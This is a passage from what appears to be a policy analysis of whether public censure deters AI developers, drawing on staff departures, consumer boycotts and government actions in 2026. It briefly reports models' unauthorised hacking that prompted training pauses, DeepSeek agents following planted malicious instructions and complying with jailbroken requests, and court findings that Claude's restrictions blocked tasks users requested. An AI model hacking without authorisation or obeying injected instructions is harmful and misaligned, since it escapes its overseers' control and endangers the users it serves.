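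*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68 percent of researchers in a 2019 survey said the field should give AI safety a higher priority. But only 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry in a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* A finding that a developer had neglected existential risk might therefore alarm fewer researchers than the public debate suggests.

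### What researchers say they would refuse

The 2019 survey also covered military work. Its 524 respondents, 17 percent of those contacted, had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Those who opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons were asked what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Three-quarters said they would avoid the work themselves, and 42 percent said they would resign or threaten to. Those who would resign or threaten to made up 31 percent of all respondents, and those who would speak out in public made up 25 percent.

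These numbers are large for an employer, but people who threaten to resign in a questionnaire do not have to follow through. People with strong views may also have been more likely to reply, and weapons provoke more disgust than a skipped safety test. An employee who avoids a project does little harm to the employer if a colleague takes it over.

Researchers consider more than a developer's reputation when choosing where to work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked people with doctorates in AI what they wanted from a job. Between 64 and 70 percent rated each of these as extremely important: room to grow, professional culture, technical challenge and ownership of their research. A developer can still offer most of these after a regulator censures it.

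### Where staff go

Two data companies have tracked hiring and retention among researchers and engineers. SignalFire counted how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Zeki Data used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports how many people each company hired for every one who left.

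| Company | Still there after two years | Hires per leaver |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The last column flatters companies that are growing fast, since they hire a lot whether or not anyone leaves. A rough correction is

leavers as a share of staff = growth rate ÷ (hires per leaver − 1)

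According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown by an average of 152 percent a year at Anthropic and 97 percent at OpenAI since 2022. If both grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 percent of its starting headcount that year and OpenAI about 21 percent. These estimates are crude because they apply multi-year averages to a single year, but Anthropic's advantage in retention is too large for growth alone to explain.

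Anthropic also has the best grades in the AI Safety Index, but Google DeepMind does not fit a link between safety grades and success in attracting or keeping staff. Its grade is well above Meta's, yet 21 percent of the people who left it in the past year went to Meta, compared with 25 percent to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI. Current and former staff told Nolan about cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the race and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with tighter rules on publishing research. None of these reasons involves a regulator, and most concern how the company treats its own researchers. Staff are second parties in the terms of the economic theory and, like customers, they may react more strongly to harm that affects them.

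### Google and OpenAI under staff pressure

Staff have pressured a large AI company into changing its plans before. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, and days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

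The resignations amounted to about 0.3 percent of the signatories, so Google was responding to the letter, the bad press and the prospect of more departures, not to a real shortage of engineers. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and the Pentagon had meanwhile continued Maven with other contractors.

In May 2024, just after two leaders of OpenAI's safety research resigned, Vox reported that the company had been making departing employees choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise it and risking the loss of equity they had already earned. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign. Within a week, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity and released most former staff from the promise.

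OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, so complying meant giving up only a threat, while keeping that threat would have frightened every employee and recruit who held shares. In the inequality for warning letters, *c* was tiny and *R* was large. In *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese commentary on *New York* magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 不懂经 (2026) warns that companies may still tie vested shares to such agreements.

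### The departures of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned in early September 2026 after three years of working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that his complaint was narrower than that phrase suggests. He thought the safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake, and he argued that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

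The best-known replies from Anthropic came from employees giving their own views, and they mostly agreed with the researcher who had resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI to pursue what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He stayed at Anthropic, which he believed was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and also stayed, blamed commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

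*Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) reports that the post received more than 115 million views. Days later, on 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes other calls by chief executives for a slowdown that same week. Coxon may have hastened these responses, but staff had been pressing for months. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised hacking, partly because of such concerns. The pause was limited, since OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

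David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI had less visible effect. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an *Atlantic* essay on 3 October, he argued that trial and error guarantees periodic failures, and that these grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay and OpenAI's reply, which conceded nothing and said the company continues to improve its safety measures. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) explains that Robinson wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants. That would be a much bigger change for OpenAI than deleting a clause from an exit agreement.

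### Money, loyalty and fear

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Few people will give up that much, and developers deliberately make leaving more expensive. OpenAI has sped up vesting for new employees and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

This puts a rough upper limit on *S*. If money can persuade staff to stay, the developer's loss is at most what it pays them to stay. Suppose a finding unsettled 200 key researchers and each took a $1.5 million bonus to stay. That would cost $300 million, the same amount the developer in the earlier example gained by skipping its tests. With a 0.3 chance of a published finding, the expected cost is $90 million. A company with Anthropic's reserves could pay that without much trouble. The limit does not apply to people whom no bonus would keep, and they may be the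 ones a safety team most needs.

Owning shares also gives employees a reason to keep quiet, because a scandal lowers the shares' value. This incentive may weaken after the company goes public, when staff can sell their shares and leave. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive worries about recruits who come for the money instead of the mission. Such recruits would probably care less about a reprimand of the company and be more likely to accept a rival's offer.

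Criticism can also unite a workforce. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. The board was part of OpenAI rather than a regulator, it gave almost no evidence for its charge, and a planned share sale gave staff a financial reason to want him back. Still, the employees' threat protected a chief executive from the people responsible for supervising him, and a regulator that announces a vague finding could provoke a similar reaction.

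Being hard to replace does not always protect employees either. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny wrongdoing and say that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside experts. This is their side of the dispute. But whether or not the charges are true, OpenAI dismissed scarce specialists at a time of intense public attention, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it greatly fears losing safety staff.

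### Would an official finding have the same effect?

Google's employees learned about Maven at work, former staff and a journalist exposed OpenAI's exit terms, and Coxon and Robinson wrote about what they had seen. None of these episodes began with a regulator's finding, so the episodes are evidence that staff can put pressure on a developer, but only indirect evidence that public censure would prompt such pressure.

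Insiders may already know what a finding reveals, in which case Alexander and Arlen's reasoning implies that it should change few of their minds, even if it surprises the public. But large developers do not tell all their employees everything, and *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on whether to work for such companies, expects them to reserve key information for senior researchers as the stakes rise. Other employees could learn from a finding what only a few had known. A finding could also help people already arguing for change, much as the ICO's reprimand helped the Ministry of Defence get the resources to clear its backlog.

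Recruits know less about a developer than its employees do, so hiring may be a more sensitive measure of censure's effects than retention. A researcher could compare the change in the number of job offers candidates turned down at xAI after the official letters of January 2026 with the change at developers that received no letters. This comparison would not separate the effect of the letters from that of the scandal that prompted them, because the press had already covered Grok's images. An official finding about something the press had not reported would allow a cleaner test.

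### Whether safety staff should leave

Whether it would be good for censure to drive people away depends on what safety researchers achieve inside these companies, and the field is divided on that. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because they can conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects each company's claim that it must win because its rivals are worse, and he does not expect governments to regulate in time.

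Bengio also concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Safety researchers at a frontier developer can use the company's computing power to study unreleased models, and can object before a launch. If they leave, the company may replace them with people who object less. Bengio has a stake in the matter because he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI meant to be safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and his essay invites readers to join such work.

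The arguments for staying, and the doubts about them, predate his essay. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* accepts that strengthening a responsible developer might be good, but notes that this cannot be true of every developer at once. Some people want insiders who can warn others at the critical moment. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* doubts this would work because junior staff may not see the evidence, a whistleblower gets only one chance, and the signs may be too unclear to convince anyone. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* goes further and claims that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic people who then make its models more capable.

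The effect of departures depends largely on who leaves. If a developer has 100 researchers, 20 of them in safety, and a finding against it drives away five from safety and two others, the safety team shrinks by a quarter and the rest of the research staff by 2.5 percent. The company then builds almost as fast with much less care. The effect is different for departures like that of Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic and whose exit did not shrink its safety team.

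People who leave can also keep working on the problem. Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team and two weeks later explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he was joining METR. A move like his takes an expert from the company but gives outside reviewers someone who knows how a frontier developer works, which should make breaches easier to find. Both *S* and *p* would then rise in the deterrence condition.

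Censure works best as a deterrent when the company fears departures and corrects the breach before anyone resigns. An authority could encourage this by publishing a deadline for the correction along with its finding. Staff who cared about the breach would then have a reason to stay and press for the correction, and a date after which to reconsider staying.

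## Effects on customers

Losing customers, *C* in the deterrence condition, could cost a developer far more than losing staff. But people often complain about a company while still using its product. On 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon, ChatGPT received almost nine times as many one-star reviews in Apple's US app store as the day before. The next day, the app had only 2 percent fewer daily users in the US than a week earlier. Both figures come from Lee's (2026) report for the app tracker Sensor Tower, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*.

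### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

Anthropic had turned down a partnership with the Pentagon because of its principles. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon would effectively replace Anthropic's models with ChatGPT in classified systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Users called for a boycott of ChatGPT, and Anthropic's chatbot Claude overtook it at the top of Apple's App Store (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026).

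Customers reacted strongly at first. US users uninstalled ChatGPT on 28 February at almost four times the previous day's rate. Claude's US downloads rose by 37 percent on the Friday of the announcement and by another 51 percent on the Saturday. A general surge of interest in chatbots can't explain Claude's jump, because downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose by only 9 percent, against a usual daily increase of 2 percent.

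ChatGPT's losses were harder to see because its worldwide mobile audience was about 60 times Claude's. If 1 percent of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60 percent. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell more sharply than use of the app, to 17 percent below the previous week.

Monthly figures are steadier. The table shows each app's share of US daily users among seven chatbot apps. The research firm Apptopia published the data, mostly in *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026).

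| App | January 2026 | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3 | 42 | 38.7 | 38.1 |
| Gemini | About 25 | 25 | About 25 | About 25 |
| Grok | 15.2 | 15.3 | 13.5 | Not given |
| Claude | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 13.1 |

ChatGPT lost about three percentage points in March, but it had also lost about three in February, almost all of it before the deal. It had lost an average of 2.5 points a month since August 2025. It is hard to tell from ChatGPT's row alone when the boycott began.

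Claude's figures show a clearer break, with daily users rising by 167 percent in March. Apptopia had at first credited Claude's success largely to a better product and advertising, because the app had been climbing since late January. A month later, with the March figures in, Apptopia's vice president of research called the jump "a step function, not a trend line". The dispute probably brought many people to Claude, but advertising makes the number harder to estimate. Anthropic spent almost 13 times as much on US advertising in the first quarter as a year earlier, according to Sensor Tower's figures in *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026).

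The protest faded within weeks. Huang reports that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March, and that uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked in the week of 9 March. In May, ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) links this to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses and does not mention the boycott.

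OpenAI still responded. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and said he would amend the contract to bar the Pentagon from using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Customers seem to have won a change in the terms, although OpenAI kept the contract. Altman's staff may also have pressed him, and the amendment was a smaller concession than giving up the deal.

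No authority had accused OpenAI of breaking a rule, but the government was shutting Anthropic out of official work. Consumers rewarded Anthropic, although the company claimed in a lawsuit that it was losing business customers because of the dispute. Official hostility can thus make *C* negative, at least among consumers who side with the company.

### Grok's growth during the scandal

xAI came under far more official criticism than OpenAI when Grok generated sexualised images of real people. Yet Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) reports that Grok's US share rose from 14 percent in December 2025 to 17.8 percent in January. The shares in that report for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to 100 percent, so they seem to leave out every other app, which would explain why the table has a lower figure for Grok.

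Grok's growth sped up at the height of the scandal. It gained an average of 1.1 points a month in 2025 and 3.8 points in January 2026. An analyst quoted by Reuters thought the main cause was promotion on X, but Kantrowitz (2026) points out that downloads surged just as the news broke that Grok would undress people on request. News coverage of the images also let readers know which chatbot would make them. In February an xAI executive boasted to staff that Grok had generated 6 billion images in 30 days, six times a figure Google had recently published for its own tool.

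Social Media Today reported that Grok's downloads later fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. The app's daily users fell by 12 percent between March and April alone, according to figures in Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026).

The timing makes it unlikely that this was a delayed punishment. Grok's share held steady in February, after the bans, the investigations and the worst of the press coverage, and fell in March, when Claude's more than doubled. If users had left in disgust, churn (the proportion of users who stop using an app) would also have risen. Grok's US churn instead fell from 45 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 36 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X*.

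Another possible cause, according to Social Media Today, is that X had restricted some of Grok's functions to paying users. If so, Grok lost users because of partial compliance, and the cost of correcting the breach (*c* in the inequality for warning letters) included losing users who had come for the feature. That would help explain why xAI kept so much of it.

The users Grok gained brought in little subscription revenue. Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI effort is flopping* reports that in a survey of more than 260,000 Americans who use AI, 0.174 percent, or about 450 people, said they paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 0.173 percent a year earlier.

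### DeepSeek after official warnings

Several governments have published warnings about the products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In South Korea, its app's daily users fell from 191,556 on 28 January 2025 to 74,688 a week later. The Korea Economic Daily's *"Privacy Concerns"... China's DeepSeek Usage Plummets Amid Warnings* attributes the fall to security concerns and government warnings.

The daily figures don't show that the government caused much of the fall. About four-fifths of it had happened by 30 January, five days before the interior ministry urged public bodies to be careful with such tools. News stories about privacy may have put people off before then, but many had probably just tried a famous new app and lost interest. ChatGPT's daily users rose by 22 percent over the same week, which suggests that Koreans had not tired of chatbots in general. The comparison is imperfect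 because the week began during the Lunar New Year holidays, and people may use ChatGPT more when they are working.

South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek on 17 February. Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads... "Trust Only ChatGPT" Gains Reflective Benefits* reports that ChatGPT's daily users rose by 9 percent that day. But the newspaper compared a Monday with a Sunday, so the rise may partly reflect higher weekday use.

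On 30 September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a highly critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

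The number of Americans using DeepSeek's app each day fell from 179,000 in September to 114,000 in March, while the US market for chatbot apps grew by 22 percent. The evaluation may have contributed, but DeepSeek may simply have been losing out to bigger apps, like other small ones. The search app Perplexity, which had no comparable government warning, fell from about 6 percent of the market in October to 2 percent in March.

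A warning has little effect on customers who can't get a safer product, and many people used DeepSeek where they had few alternatives. Microsoft's research, as summarized by ClickOrlando (2026), found low use in North America and Europe but high use in countries such as Russia, Iran and Cuba, where American services face restrictions. In many places the app was also the default chatbot on Chinese phones.

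### Businesses and the price of leaving

After the government's evaluation, consumers drifted away from DeepSeek's app, while American businesses bought more of its models and those of its Chinese rivals. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models, measures use in tokens, the units of text that models process. Chinese models' share of US companies' tokens there had averaged 11 percent over a year. From early February 2026, it was above 30 percent every week and peaked at 46 percent, according to Quartz (2026).

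OpenRouter's data exaggerates the shift because the platform attracts developers who like to compare models and switch. The payments company Ramp has data on a broader range of businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that, among those buying AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open and Chinese models rose only from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July, and that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. Neither source shows businesses leaving, though growth might have been faster without the evaluation.

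The main attraction of Chinese models is price. According to OpenRouter, they are 60 to 90 percent cheaper than the leading American ones. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li, 2026), an article in a Chinese state-run weekly, reports that Lindy, a San Francisco startup, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on salaries. It moved to DeepSeek and cut the cost of running its AI by 90 percent. Its founder called the switch "a very, very simple business decision".

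Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a Chinese model and would have to pay $10 million for an American one. Switching would cost it an extra $9 million a year, plus the engineers' time. It will stay unless it expects the flaws identified in an official finding to cost it more than that. Official criticism can even make the model more appealing to such a buyer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the government's second evaluation, put the newer model about eight months behind the frontier, which is good enough for many tasks at a tenth of the price.

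Businesses can also deal with part of the risk without changing models. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a company can run them on American servers and keep its data out of China. Airbnb said its use of Chinese models was "limited" and went only through American providers, according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*. But hosting a model elsewhere does not fix its weakness against planted instructions, because that weakness is in the model itself.

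In April 2026, two House committees wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, to ask why they used Chinese models, as Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports. They sent a similar letter to the delivery company DoorDash in July. Such letters put pressure on a developer through its customers, who have their own reputations to protect. They may also lead customers to hide which models they use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that American businesses used Chinese models widely, that much of this use was hard to track, and that replacing a model could take months.

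Many South Korean companies and government agencies blocked DeepSeek or barred employees from using it for work, PBS News reported when the country's privacy regulator suspended downloads. The regulator had found that DeepSeek was not open about passing data to third parties. The companies had acted before that finding appeared, so their own worries about data must have been enough to prompt them. Microsoft, which sells competing products, also banned its staff from using DeepSeek.

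The largest documented removal was compulsory. The US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had, including other companies' products built with them, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order is dated 24 July 2026, almost ten months after the first evaluation. Agencies can request exceptions, and private use is not affected. A software supplier that wants to sell to those agencies now has a reason to drop DeepSeek, whatever it thinks of the evaluation.

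DeepSeek's case may understate what an American developer would lose from public censure. A business that left OpenAI for Anthropic or Google would probably face a much smaller price difference than one that left DeepSeek, and OpenAI's missed sales targets suggest that businesses do switch between these American companies. However, they appear to have switched for better coding tools rather than because of censure.

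### Which breaches customers notice

Most of these reactions fit the theory of second-party and third-party harm. Korean companies blocked DeepSeek because they feared for their own data. Grok's victims were the people in the photographs, and users had often requested the images themselves, so few users had a reason of their own to leave.

The ChatGPT boycott fits the theory less well, since few users expected a military contract to harm them personally. Some may have feared surveillance, which Altman's amendment addressed. Others objected on principle and could easily switch to a free rival. Business customers will rarely have both a simple story to react to and an equally good substitute.

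A missing safety report gives customers little to react to. The omission doesn't make the chatbot's answers any worse, and users would have to read about it to know it had happened. An authority could make its finding more relevant by explaining what the missing tests mean for buyers. For example, if a developer skipped tests of whether outsiders can hijack its agents, a bank that lets those agents handle customers' accounts has a reason to care.

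Before any breach, buyers could also negotiate contracts that let them leave without penalty after a published finding, or that require the developer to show within 30 days that it has corrected the fault. The developer would then know in advance which revenue a finding would put at risk.

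## Effects on relations with government

Governments buy AI, but they also control things no other customer can offer. AI developers want government contracts, permission to release models and sell them abroad, land and power for data centres, and favourable law, such as a federal statute that overrides stricter state ones. Public censure that puts any of these at risk adds to *G* in the deterrence condition.

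A reprimand can affect a developer's contracts and permits only by swaying officials who have a choice, so *G* depends on how much discretion officials have and whether they share the view of the authority that issued the reprimand. A minister who allocates scarce grid connections can act on a reprimand much more freely than a purchasing officer bound by strict bidding rules. The best evidence so far concerns contracts and permission to release models.

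### How the Pentagon came to exclude Anthropic

The most serious clash between a government and an AI developer began with a disagreement over contract terms. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

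On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage. He also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused two days later.

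On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of endangering American lives. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told all companies that do business with the military to end any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. Several agencies stopped using Claude that day.

The formal designation followed on 3 March and was narrower, covering only national security systems. A four-page memo explaining the decision claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and objected to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon also excluded Anthropic under a second law, passed in 2018.

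### The losses Anthropic claimed

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. If the measures took full effect, Anthropic expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars of revenue in 2026.

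Anthropic made these forecasts to support a lawsuit, though the government did not rebut them. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the claimed loss was at least 20 times as large, so most of it would have come from other customers.

Hegseth's order explains much of the difference, because it made dealing with Anthropic risky for thousands of other companies. Packin and Jabotinsky's *Blacklisting or Banning Technologies That Scare Us* distinguishes blacklisting from banning and describes the "implicit sanctions" that can follow, such as a damaged reputation and more difficulty getting credit. A defence contractor could safely ignore a reprimand of Anthropic, but it could have lost its own contracts by ignoring Hegseth's order.

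### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, which disagreed about why the government had acted.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's and Hegseth's orders; designation under the older law | Exclusion under the 2018 law |
| Decision | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by 2–1 (25 September 2026) |
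| Main reason the court saw for the measures | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Other agencies may use Claude | The Pentagon may exclude it |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had suspended the measures on 26 March. In August she ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no fair chance to respond. The main concern in the memo was also unfounded, since Anthropic cannot access or alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers.

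The Washington court was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other exclusion, weighing the financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concerns. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

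On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion stands for now. When the two courts first split in April, MeriTalk explained that the exclusion kept contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work but not elsewhere.

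### Separating the condemnation from the ban

Anthropic's case does not show the effect of censure alone. The Pentagon did not accuse the company of breaking a safety rule, and the condemnation came with an exclusion and a boycott. The customers who called Anthropic in alarm were reacting to all three.

The injunction of 26 March partly separated the effects of the government's measures from those of its officials' statements. It suspended Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, but what the two men had said about the company remained public. If their statements had caused most of the damage, customers should have kept leaving. The government pointed to news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was instead growing. Lin reasonably gave this little weight, because growth under an injunction is weak evidence of what the ban would have done.

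That period is more useful for judging the effect of censure, because a president had called the company a danger to the troops, the threat behind his words had shrunk, and sales still grew. The comparison is rough, since the exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force, a judge had publicly sided with Anthropic, and Claude was popular for other reasons. Sales might also have grown faster without the dispute. Still, the pattern suggests the ban frightened business customers more than the insults did.

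Condemnation also brought Anthropic allies. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists one outside brief in the government's favour and 15 in the company's, from groups that included retired military officers, former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic still lost, so this support did not protect it where the law gave officials wide discretion.

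Lin thought the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, which would mean it was aiming at general deterrence. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warns that US companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, one of the associations that had backed Anthropic, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply-chain risk.

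*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential product. If other developers share his reading, they will be more careful about contract terms. If they share Lin's, they may say less in public about the dangers of AI, including dangers that regulators need to know about.

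OpenAI, at least, was not completely deterred from setting limits, since Altman sought his amendment on surveillance days after Anthropic's exclusion.

### xAI's contracts during the Grok scandal

xAI lost no such ground in Washington while other authorities were condemning Grok. In July 2025 it had won a Pentagon agreement with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's, and in September the government's purchasing agency arranged to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each. On 12 January 2026, the day Ofcom opened its formal investigation of X, Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks. In February, with investigations open in California, London and Brussels, xAI agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems.

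None of the authorities that condemned Grok controlled a federal contract. The Pentagon was also buying something unrelated to the scandal, and xAI was willing to accept terms that Anthropic had refused. The case shows that a developer can keep the federal government's favour while state and foreign authorities condemn it. It leaves open what effect a federal agency's critical finding would have had, because no federal agency had published one about Grok's images.

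The two cases point to the same weakness in *G* as a deterrent. In the first months of 2026, the federal government excluded a developer that insisted on limits to the use of its model and expanded its work with one whose model was producing illegal images. A developer looking only at these decisions would have learned little about the value of a good safety record.

### Permission to release a model

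Control over releases gives officials more leverage than contracts do, because developers earn most of a new model's revenue from customers outside government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how this control grew in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. An executive order of 2 June set up a process for overseeing such models but stated that the relevant section did not authorise a mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both.

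On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested this, and Altman called it "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for frontier models but did not publish it.

The administration calls this framework voluntary. Its June order states that developers do not need the government's permission to release a model. The administration's concern was security, after Mythos had shown what such models could do to computer networks. The Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of Trump, counters that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. It also concedes that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them.

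The main evidence that OpenAI felt threatened is that its limited launch came two weeks after the controls on Anthropic. OpenAI may also have agreed that GPT-5.6 needed a cautious start. Altman's "bad news" comment suggests the company would not have chosen the delay itself, but people often accept an unwelcome request because they see the reason for it. The restrictions on Anthropic did not last indefinitely, and it released a newer Fable model in November.

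Even a short delay can cost a developer more than bad publicity does. If a new model would bring in an extra $30 million a day (an invented figure), a 12-day wait, the time between OpenAI's limited launch and its clearance, would hold back $360 million. The four reputational losses in the earlier worked example totaled $250 million. Much of the delayed revenue would arrive later, but a rival could win some of those customers in the meantime.

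### Fear of officials and obedience to rules

When officials can hold up a release without explaining why, a developer has reason to fear their displeasure even if they publish nothing. That makes a private frown powerful. It does not necessarily make developers safer, because what matters for deterrence is how much *more* a developer risks by breaking a rule than by obeying it:

incentive to obey = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*

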